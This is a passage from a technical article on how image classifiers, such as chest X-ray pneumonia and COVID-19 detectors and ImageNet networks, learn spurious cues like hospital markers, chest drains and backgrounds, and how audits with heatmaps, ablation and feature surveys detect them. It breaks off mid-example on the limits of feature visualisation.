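The difference would matter to a hospital. With the cut-off set to catch about 95 per cent of pneumonia cases in each test set, the joint network cleared 70.6 per cent of patients without pneumonia in the pooled set but only 23.0 per cent in the Indiana set.

The networks could have achieved the high pooled score from the lungs alone if Mount Sinai's inpatients with pneumonia looked much sicker than the average NIH patient. To test whether the networks used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

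| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The last row is the best evidence against the innocent explanation. In this cohort, almost all the patients with pneumonia came from NIH, and about half of those without it came from Mount Sinai, where patients were generally sicker. The AUC rose from 0.739 in the balanced cohort to 0.849, although this mix should have been harder for a network that used only the lungs. Sorting by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, so a network that combined the hospital with some real signs of disease could plausibly reach 0.849.

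The fall in Indiana is less certain than the internal rise, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 for the first cohort and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

### Which network the heatmap came from

People often describe this study as using a heatmap to show that a pneumonia detector focused on a metal token (the laterality marker). For example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) cites it for the finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

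The heatmap came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. It recognised 99.95 per cent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal token. This showed that the hospital was recognisable from the image, and the cohorts with engineered pneumonia rates showed that the pneumonia networks used that information. The paper has no such heatmap for the pneumonia network, and nobody tested whether the pneumonia networks relied on the token to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues wrote only that models "can leverage" such features when they correlate with disease.

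The token was also far from the only clue, so painting it out would probably not have hidden the hospital. It stands out in the published heatmaps because the researchers subtracted the average contribution across the image, leaving only the most influential regions. Without that step, much of the image pointed to the hospital. They divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that an average of 35.7 regions per X-ray, and never fewer than 21, were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. These regions belong to a late layer, where each value also draws on surrounding pixels, so the count may exaggerate how widely the evidence was spread.

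Training on a single hospital would not have removed the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent).

Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues, and the researchers who first reported the chest-drain problem did not use feature visualisation or unit ablation. Their cases show what an auditor has to find, but they provide no direct evidence that these tools would detect it.

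### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. They had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. A network could therefore do well by using differences between the collections, without learning anything about the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues checked whether this had happened. As DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers usually released instructions for building a model instead of the trained model. The team therefore built a representative network, varied it, and audited hundreds of models. Their results apply to these reconstructions, and only by inference to the published models. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington,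 reported that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study that year and that DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

Their first dataset, built to imitate common practice, combined 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on images from their own sources and badly on the first dataset. This surprised the researchers, because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. However, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

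DeGrave and colleagues tested three other possible causes of the drop. The first was network size, since large networks might be especially prone to learning spurious cues, but two simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The second was training the network to recognise 15 conditions at once, but training it on COVID-19 alone did not help. The third was that the two datasets might have defined a positive case differently. X-rays in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while many Spanish patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test, whatever their lungs looked like. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

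They then looked for the cues. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm (the muscle below the lungs). Janizek told the Allen School that "problems only become clear once you look at many images."

The team also generated counterfactual images, showing how an X-ray might look if the patient had the opposite diagnosis. They trained one generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and another to do the reverse. A further network was trained to distinguish the generated images from real X-rays, and the generators improved until it often failed. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to reproduce the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, consistent with real differences in disease, but they also added or removed laterality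 markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

The generators had learned from the images and not from the classifiers, so these changes show only which differences the data contained. When tested on the altered images, however, the classifiers usually gave the opposite diagnosis, so the alterations must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. This test cannot show how much the lungs, markers and borders each mattered, because they all changed together.

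DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature of an X-ray at a time and measured how the model's output changed. They first swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. They also moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images. This raised the log-odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches raised them by more.

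These edits are the study's best evidence of reliance on markers, but the results are for individual X-rays. They show that a marker can dominate a prediction but give little indication of how often this happens.

### Why an external test can miss a cue

DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a model can do well at a new hospital by relying on a cue that accompanies the disease there too, a problem already familiar from chest drains.

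One possible cue of this kind is the projection, which is whether the X-ray beam passes through the patient from front to back or from back to front. If staff at every hospital tended to use the front-to-back view for sicker patients, a COVID-19 model that relied on the projection would do fairly well however many hospitals the developer tested it at. The researchers found that networks could recognise both the projection and the patient's sex at new sites. The patient's position in the picture also differed between positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both datasets.

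The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. Half of that performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest probably came from cues present at both the original and new hospitals. The drop is well supported. The evidence for shared cues is weaker for sex and projection, because the researchers showed that a network can learn to recognise them, not that the COVID-19 models relied on them. For position, they also have evidence from the shoulder edit.

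### A detector for the treatment

Chest drains, which treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), are a clearer example of a cue found at many hospitals. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed an existing network's errors on NIH's public X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80 per cent had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

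A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would tend to miss untreated patients, for whom the condition can be life-threatening. Patients with drains are at much lower risk. The model could also raise false alarms for patients whose lung has re-expanded but whose drain is still in place.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network relied on drains, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that a pneumothorax model's confidence was consistently higher when a drain was present. This was true even in patients without a pneumothorax, for whom the size of the collapse cannot be the explanation.

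Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with new models. They trained on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test had 300 X-rays with pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the latter showed a drain. These are the AUCs after training on 24,000 images:

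| X-rays with pneumothorax | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A model that detected only drains would score 1.0 in the first row and 0.5 in the last, so this one must have relied on other things too. But the NIH column shows how an external test can mislead. If a developer had tested the model at NIH only on treated patients, the AUC of 0.811 would have matched the 0.810 from the mixed internal test. The model would have seemed to transfer perfectly, even though it had lost much of its usefulness for untreated patients.

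More training data from the same source only modestly narrowed the gap between CheXpert patients with and without drains, from 0.104 with 4,000 training images to 0.080 with 24,000.

A network's activations can help find such groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by their activations just before the final scores, then compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent in the low-error one. But the method did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, and someone still has to look at the clusters and notice the drains. Later researchers searched for drain features with a sparse autoencoder, and a 2026 study examined attention heads; this work belongs with the ablation experiments.

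### Cues outside the lungs

Some cues are harder to point to than drains and tokens. A simple way to check for cues of any kind outside the lungs is to remove the lungs from the images and see whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative images.

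A network trained on whole X-rays detected effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were masked out, and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. A radiology resident with five years' experience found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

Reliance on spurious cues is not the only possible explanation for the AUC of 0.47. Fluid collects around the edge of the lung, so a tight outline may cut some of it off. The network may also have failed because lungs on a blank background are unlike anything in its training data. When Sourget and colleagues kept a rectangle around the lungs instead, the AUC was 0.91.

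Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still scored at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, though little remained except the margins of the image. This result is harder to explain away, although the size of the missing rectangle reveals the size of the lungs, which could help a little. On NIH images, the same networks scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on five conditions, which suggests that many of the cues were specific to the Spanish data. But networks trained only on the lungs also transferred poorly, so this comparison doesn't settle whether they were.

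Heatmaps explained some of these predictions. For predictions of an enlarged heart, they highlighted pacemakers, which often accompany heart disease but do not cause the heart to enlarge. On images without lungs, they highlighted parts of the edges with no apparent connection to disease. Sourget and colleagues add that such maps may miss scanner noise.

### Cues that people cannot see

Contrast and sharpness depend on the scanner, its settings and the software that processes the image, so they can differ between hospitals without anyone noticing. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to search a dataset for these differences. They split 46,894 normal X-rays into two halves at random and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. None of the patients had labelled disease, so a network trained to tell the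 halves apart could only learn the alteration.

Zhang and colleagues then tested each detector on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. The detectors performed close to chance on the original images and separated the two groups perfectly after the researchers altered one group's images. Finally, the researchers tested the detectors on other COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to detect COVID-19. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

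They also compared COVID-19 classifiers trained on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images:

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia | US multi-centre collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who chose between these models by their internal scores would pick the wrong one. The table does not show that contrast and sharpness caused the failure, because COVIDx may contain other cues, such as markers. The detectors show only that the classifier could have used the cues.

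Even the way a picture is stored can become a cue. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave each category of everyday photographs its own JPEG compression setting and varied the share of images that followed this rule. As the share rose, the networks became more accurate on test photographs compressed by the same rule and, once the link was strong, less accurate on the originals. They also became better at identifying things the researchers had not manipulated, such as the make of the camera. X-rays may behave differently, but Zech and colleagues had already listed image compression among the differences that could reveal which hospital an X-ray came from.

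Some recent evidence links these low-level properties to errors on X-rays. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped images by how their variation in brightness was divided between broad shapes and fine detail. A network's AUC for detecting disease varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes almost twice as much. Visible and demographic differences did not readily account for this. The result identifies images on which the network is unreliable but not the reason, since the balance of broad shapes and fine detail could reflect the scanner, the patient's build or something else.

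### When there is nothing to recognise

Feature visualisation and dataset examples both depend on someone recognising what the pictures have in common. An auditor could recognise a metal token, an arrow or a drain. But the top 50 images for a unit that responds to slightly low contrast would look like ordinary X-rays, and the auditor might give up on the unit or settle on something else the patients happened to share. A synthetic image might not help the auditor recognise a texture left by compression, for the same reason as with Northside's grain.

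Auditors can sometimes use scanner records to identify a cue they can't see in the images. If nearly all of a unit's top images came from one scanner, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the unit responds to that scanner, and could then compare patients with the same diagnosis on different scanners. This works only if someone kept the records. DeGrave and colleagues called for datasets to report how hospitals acquired and processed their images, partly so that experts could predict the likely cues.

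Ablation does not require the auditor to recognise a cue in a picture. In principle, the auditor could switch off each unit in turn and look for effects that differ between hospitals, but this might miss a cue that many units encode.

In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025), Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues trained networks to distinguish public from private insurance on X-rays with no recorded disease. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70. The researchers could not identify the cue, but suggested that it might come from equipment, patterns of care or the effects of poverty on the body. They divided the X-rays into nine squares and blanked out one at a time. The AUC stayed between 0.651 and 0.667, compared with 0.668 for the same network design on whole images. When they kept only one square, the AUC was still between 0.592 and 0.638. An auditor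 who only blanked out single squares would have found no region that mattered much, although every square contained information about insurance type.

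## Surveys of the features inside ImageNet classifiers

In the chest X-ray cases, someone noticed a drain, a tag or an odd score and then looked for an explanation. A survey starts from the network. Researchers list the features that matter most to each class, look at pictures of each feature, and judge whether the feature belongs to the object. Two groups have done this for ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes of everyday photographs. The photographs are easier to judge than X-rays because anyone can recognise a bird feeder.

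### Sorting features into core and spurious

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) surveyed 232 ImageNet classes using a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network whose last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. The network was adversarially trained, meaning its training images included small alterations designed to fool it. Singla and Feizi used such a network because it gives recognisable synthetic images.

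Nobody could inspect all 2,048 units for every class, so the researchers kept only the top five per class. They ranked units much as in the two-hospital audit, by weight multiplied by average activation on the images that the network assigned to the class. An earlier method had ranked units by how well they predicted the network's mistakes, but that misses a unit that produces right answers for the wrong reason. Five units can still miss much of what a standard classifier uses, since Wong and colleagues had shown that even the top ten can.

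This left 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit. For each pair, crowd workers saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the same images that an optimiser had altered to raise the activation further. When one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, for example, the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary examples, then decided whether the unit responded to part of the main object, to a separate object or to the background. Singla and Feizi called the feature "core" if most workers chose the main object, and "spurious" if most chose one of the other answers.

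The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five features spurious. Spurious features were more common among those ranked fourth or fifth than among those ranked higher, so examining more features per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 features were spurious, across 357 classes. One unit, which seems to respond to mountains, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Switching that unit off to stop the model using it for "alpine ibex" would therefore make the model worse at recognising volcanoes.

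The workers also answered a narrower question than an auditor would ask. They decided whether something was part of the object, whereas a spurious cue, in the sense that matters for X-rays, gives no evidence for the label. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is there, and its glare may hide the match. Singla and colleagues use this example to argue that spurious features can be useful. The count of 630 therefore includes a good deal of reasonable context.

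### Adding noise to the cue

The workers' labels do not show whether a network relies on a feature. To test this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated each unit most and added noise where the unit was active:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is random noise, m is the heatmap (with values from 0 to 1), and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. They set the noise strength σ to 0.25, which leaves the picture recognisable. They avoided black patches because a network may react to the patch itself.

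Singla and Feizi tested a standard ResNet-50 and other standard networks, though the features came from a different network. The standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 per cent of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes were an extreme case, but in 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature. Averaged over the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones, and Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks did not distinguish between the two.

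The follow-up study found flaws in this comparison. The two averages came from different images and classes, and the heatmaps for spurious features were less reliable. The regions also overlapped, so noise aimed at the background could cover much of the object. The overlap doesn't explain the drake result well, since noise on the birds themselves did little harm, but it could easily have distorted the averages.

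Singla and colleagues therefore used the same images for both tests and treated everything outside an enlarged core region as spurious. They also allowed for the fact that some networks tolerate noise of any kind better than others:

relative core sensitivity = (A − B) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

A is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, B is the accuracy with noise inside it, and m is the average of A and B. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If A is 0.7 and B is 0.3, the score is 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. If a more noise-tolerant network has an A of 0.9 and a B of 0.7, the gap is half as large, but the score is higher, at 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

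Across 42 networks, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for vision transformers. Both averages are positive, so on the corrected test the networks depended more, on average, on the object than on its surroundings. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how much more a network depended on the object. Two networks whose ordinary accuracy differed by 0.37 points differed by 9.23 points when noise covered everything but the core region.

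### Splitting a class score into components

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful for "hummingbird" if the network labels a feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

They also searched for directions instead of single units. Take one class, and let φ(x) be the list of activations in the last layer before the scores and w the list of that class's weights. Multiplying them entry by entry gives a list of contributions:

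ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x)

The sum of this list, plus a constant b, is the class's score f(x) before the network converts it to a probability. Let ψ̄ be the average list over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis finds directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the lists vary along them. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

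C = Σ (ψ(x) − ψ̄)(ψ(x) − ψ̄)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training images of the class. Any image's difference from the average is the sum of its parts along these directions:

ψ(x) − ψ̄ = Σ vₗ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding up the entries on both sides then splits the score into one contribution per component:

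f(x) = Σ αₗ(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄⟩ + b, where αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩

and 1 is a list of ones. For example, suppose there are only two units, and an image's contributions exceed the average by (2, 1). If v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), then α₁ = 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and α₂ = 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. They add up to 3, which is how far the score exceeds that of an average image.

This suits cues that appear in only some images of a class, because those images differ from the rest in the same way. For "hummingbird", the second component corresponded to feeders, which are visible in 15 per cent of the training images and partly visible in another 15 per cent. In the network that Singla and Feizi had used, the five leading units for the class had similar top images, and none revealed the feeder. For "groom", four of the five leading units had nearly the same top images, yet the workers had called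 three of them spurious and one core, mostly by a single vote. However, no component would reveal a cue that contributed equally to every image of a class, because it would affect only the constant terms.

### Choosing the suspects

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation and synthesised an image for each by raising α. They started from plain grey, so nothing in the image came from a photograph, and limited the total change. They then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. An image that shows a feeder and no bird is already a strong hint that the feeder is harmful.

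For each component, a labeller viewed the synthetic image, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps. The labeller marked the component as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the object. A second labeller checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes. This is fewer than the earlier survey's 630, but the criteria were much stricter. The stricter survey also found spurious features in classes where the earlier one had reported none, including 46 of the 100 classes from which Neuhaus and colleagues later built a benchmark.

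### Photographs of the cue without the object

To confirm that the features were harmful, they sorted nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by α and looked for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Where OpenImages had too few, they searched the photo site Flickr as well. Four networks, three of them standard, labelled graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala" and the American flag "flagpole". The networks also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

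An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem with empty feeders, because it contains no pictures of them. Other cues appear in two classes, such as jets of water, which are found in pictures of both fireboats and fountains. They appear more often with fireboats, and the networks labelled many fountains "fireboat". These errors lower ordinary test accuracy, but the score alone would not show that the jets caused them.

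The benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. The AUC for a class measures how well the network's probability for that class separates test images of the object from photographs of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, before and after a repair called SpuFix.

| Network | Training images | AUC before | AUC after SpuFix |
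|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet helped, probably because it has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus.

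Neuhaus and colleagues chose photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified, so these scores do not estimate how often a network fails on ordinary pictures. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, which may have lowered its score. But the robust network from the earlier survey was not used to choose the photographs, and it still scored only 0.651.

A high AUC can also be falsely reassuring. The second ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill" but still gave that label to more than 70 per cent of the pictures of handwriting without a quill. Its AUC was high because its confidence was lower for these pictures than for those of real quills.

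### Subtracting the spurious components

SpuFix removes the spurious components from the class score:

f_fixed(x) = f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

where the sum covers only the components that the labellers marked as spurious. This is a kind of ablation, and it needs no retraining. It leaves negative contributions alone because they may correspond to a different pattern.

The components belong to the robust network, so they have to be matched to directions in another network before that network can be repaired. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the other network's contributions that varies most closely with α across the training images of the class. They then remove the positive contributions along the matched directions. Accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent for the robust network and did not change for the others in the table. Some of the correct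 answers the robust network lost were on test images where the object was not visible, and it had got these right only because of the cue.

The benchmark and the repair both use α, so some of the improvement could come from that overlap. As a check, the researchers collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using α or any network's predictions. SpuFix reduced the robust network's false labels from six to three for "hummingbird", from eight to four for "gondola" and from seven to none for "flagpole". The test was small, but it suggests the improvement is unlikely to be only an artefact of how the researchers chose the pictures. The gains were slight for the strongest networks, and SpuFix can only remove cues that the survey has found.

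### Networks chosen for their pictures

Both surveys took their features from adversarially trained networks, which may rely more on spurious cues than standard networks do. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained networks with standard ones and found that the adversarially trained networks generally relied more on backgrounds.

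Their explanation is that an attacker with a fixed budget of changes can concentrate them all on the object if the network uses only the object, but must spread them more thinly if the network also uses the background. This argument applies when the budget limits the total size of the changes, as it did for the network in the first survey. If the budget instead limits each pixel separately, the attacker can alter the background without making smaller changes to the object, and the effect appears only when the background signal is large compared with the object's.

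One test replaced the backgrounds in photographs with backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.7 per cent for a standard ResNet-50 and by 18.9 per cent for one trained against the largest adversarial attacks. A survey of a robust network is therefore likely to exaggerate how much a standard network relies on the same cues.

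Standard networks also mislabelled the photographs from Neuhaus and colleagues, which largely answers this objection for the cues they tested. But neither survey could find cues that only standard networks use. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to the pixels, so it may also remove reliance on faint grain or compression patterns. An auditor of X-ray models would want to know about these cues.

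### Checks with generated images

A photograph search can find only existing pictures, whereas an image generator can add suspected cues to pictures of other things. Augustin and two colleagues, who had all worked on the Neuhaus survey, used their generator to do this with pictures of a fireboat and an alligator. They altered each picture to raise the value of the component that the survey had marked as spurious for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier's prediction changed to "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared.

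The unit that added or removed sand around a fiddler crab came from the first survey, as did a unit for "prairie chicken" that added or removed dry grass. The altered images in Singla and Feizi's survey had raised the activations of such units even further, but they contained mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. They could help a worker guess what a unit responds to, but were poor evidence that the classifier relied on it.

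Augustin and colleagues raised the activity of four units that the workers had called spurious and four they had called core, then measured the share of each unit's heatmap that fell outside the object. It was between 0.77 and 0.86 for the spurious units and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the core ones. The true gap may be larger, because the generator is meant to keep the object unchanged, which pushes activity into the background even for core units. Eight units are too few to estimate how many of the workers' labels were right. The method could also miss cues that the generator cannot produce.

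### Finding suspects from links between concepts

In all these surveys, people had to look at pictures for every candidate feature before they could flag it as a possible spurious cue. They also had to do this in *BlueGlass* (2025), which applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that locates objects in photographs. The images that activated one feature most strongly all contained hands, which suggested that the network might use a hand as a shortcut for recognising an object.

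Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to find suspects in vision transformers automatically. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It turns the input to each of the transformer's processing blocks into a few active features, and uses these to predict the output of that block and later ones. Its weights then show how strongly each feature promotes another:

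w(s → t) = ⟨Σ dₛ,ₗ, eₜ⟩

Here dₛ,ₗ is what feature s adds to layer l, the sum runs over the layers between the two features, and eₜ is the pattern that activates feature t. Some strong links join features that are rarely active together, so the researchers multiply w by the share of cases in which both are active.

Replacing the ten most strongly linked concepts for each of 50 classes with their average values reduced the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels from 70 to 44 per cent. Replacing random concepts reduced it only to 66 per cent. This is good evidence that the links identify important concepts, but it does not show which of those concepts are spurious.

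The researchers find the feature that most influences a class's score, then flag other features that are strongly linked to it but rarely active with it in images of the class. They take these images from three collections to reduce the influence of any one. This rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both, so the demonstration confirms known cases and gives no false-alarm rate. Someone still has to look at pictures to work out what a flagged feature means.

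The rule also depends on the cue being rare. In the invented hospital example, 800 of the 900 patients with pneumonia have a round tag. A tag feature would be strongly linked to the diagnosis and usually active with it, and Chen and colleagues call such concepts "causal". An auditor using the rule would therefore fail to flag the tag as spurious, unless the collection also included many pneumonia patients from hospitals that use other tags.

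## Whether the pictures tell an auditor the truth: theory and reader studies

In both ImageNet surveys, people judged what a feature responds to by looking at pictures of it. The accuracy of their judgements depends on whether the pictures represent the feature faithfully and whether people can interpret them. Researchers have studied faithfulness by tracking how a network processes synthetic images and by proving what can and cannot be inferred from the image that most activates a unit. They have tested interpretation by showing people the pictures and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to a new image.

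### The path through the network

A synthetic image for "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, since its purpose is to explain how the network processes real cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used Olah and colleagues' method to synthesise images for the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for one class, so nobody has to guess what it should respond to.

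They ran the synthetic images through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if two images put the units in a similar order from most to least active. They then rescaled it, which amounts to this:

scaled similarity = (s − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s is the similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and a synthetic cat and a cat photograph at 0.35. The scaled similarity is then (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

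Through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the measured similarity was close to 0, meaning that a cat photograph had no more in common with a synthetic cat than with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third, but one would expect that, because the optimiser was raising the activation of a unit at the very end of the network.

Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, since a good drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and textures. But the mismatch continued into layers where units respond to parts of objects. The check covered one method and one network, and a method that passed it could still mislead in other ways.

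Later methods have had a similar problem. *VITAL* tested a ResNet-50 on the class images that two earlier methods had synthesised for it. The network assigned only 21 per cent of the images from the Fourier method to the intended class, and 29 per cent of those from the method that fixes the strength of every wave. One image for "Maltese dog" scored 0.41 for "silky terrier" and 0.20 for "coral reef".

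VITAL's own images reached 99.9 per cent. It adjusts the image until the activations in several layers are distributed much as they are for a set of real reference images, rather than maximising one activation. It would probably do better on the check by Geirhos and colleagues, though partly because it optimises something close to what the check measures. The reference images also bring back correlations in the data, such as the one between Northside's tags and its scanner's grain. To try to prevent this, VITAL weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit, so the picture is only as trustworthy as that estimate.

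### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a perfect visualisation could reveal. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the optimiser finds the images with the very lowest and very highest activations, so that the auditor knows

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The auditor then uses some rule D to predict the activation on every other image. One rule is always to guess halfway between f_min and f_max, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every f of such a kind and every rule D, there is another function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

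max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

A small invented example shows why. Reduce an X-ray to two numbers between 0 and 1, the brightness of the tag t and the cloudiness of the lung c, and consider two units:

f = 0.9t + 0.1c

g = 0.1t + 0.9c

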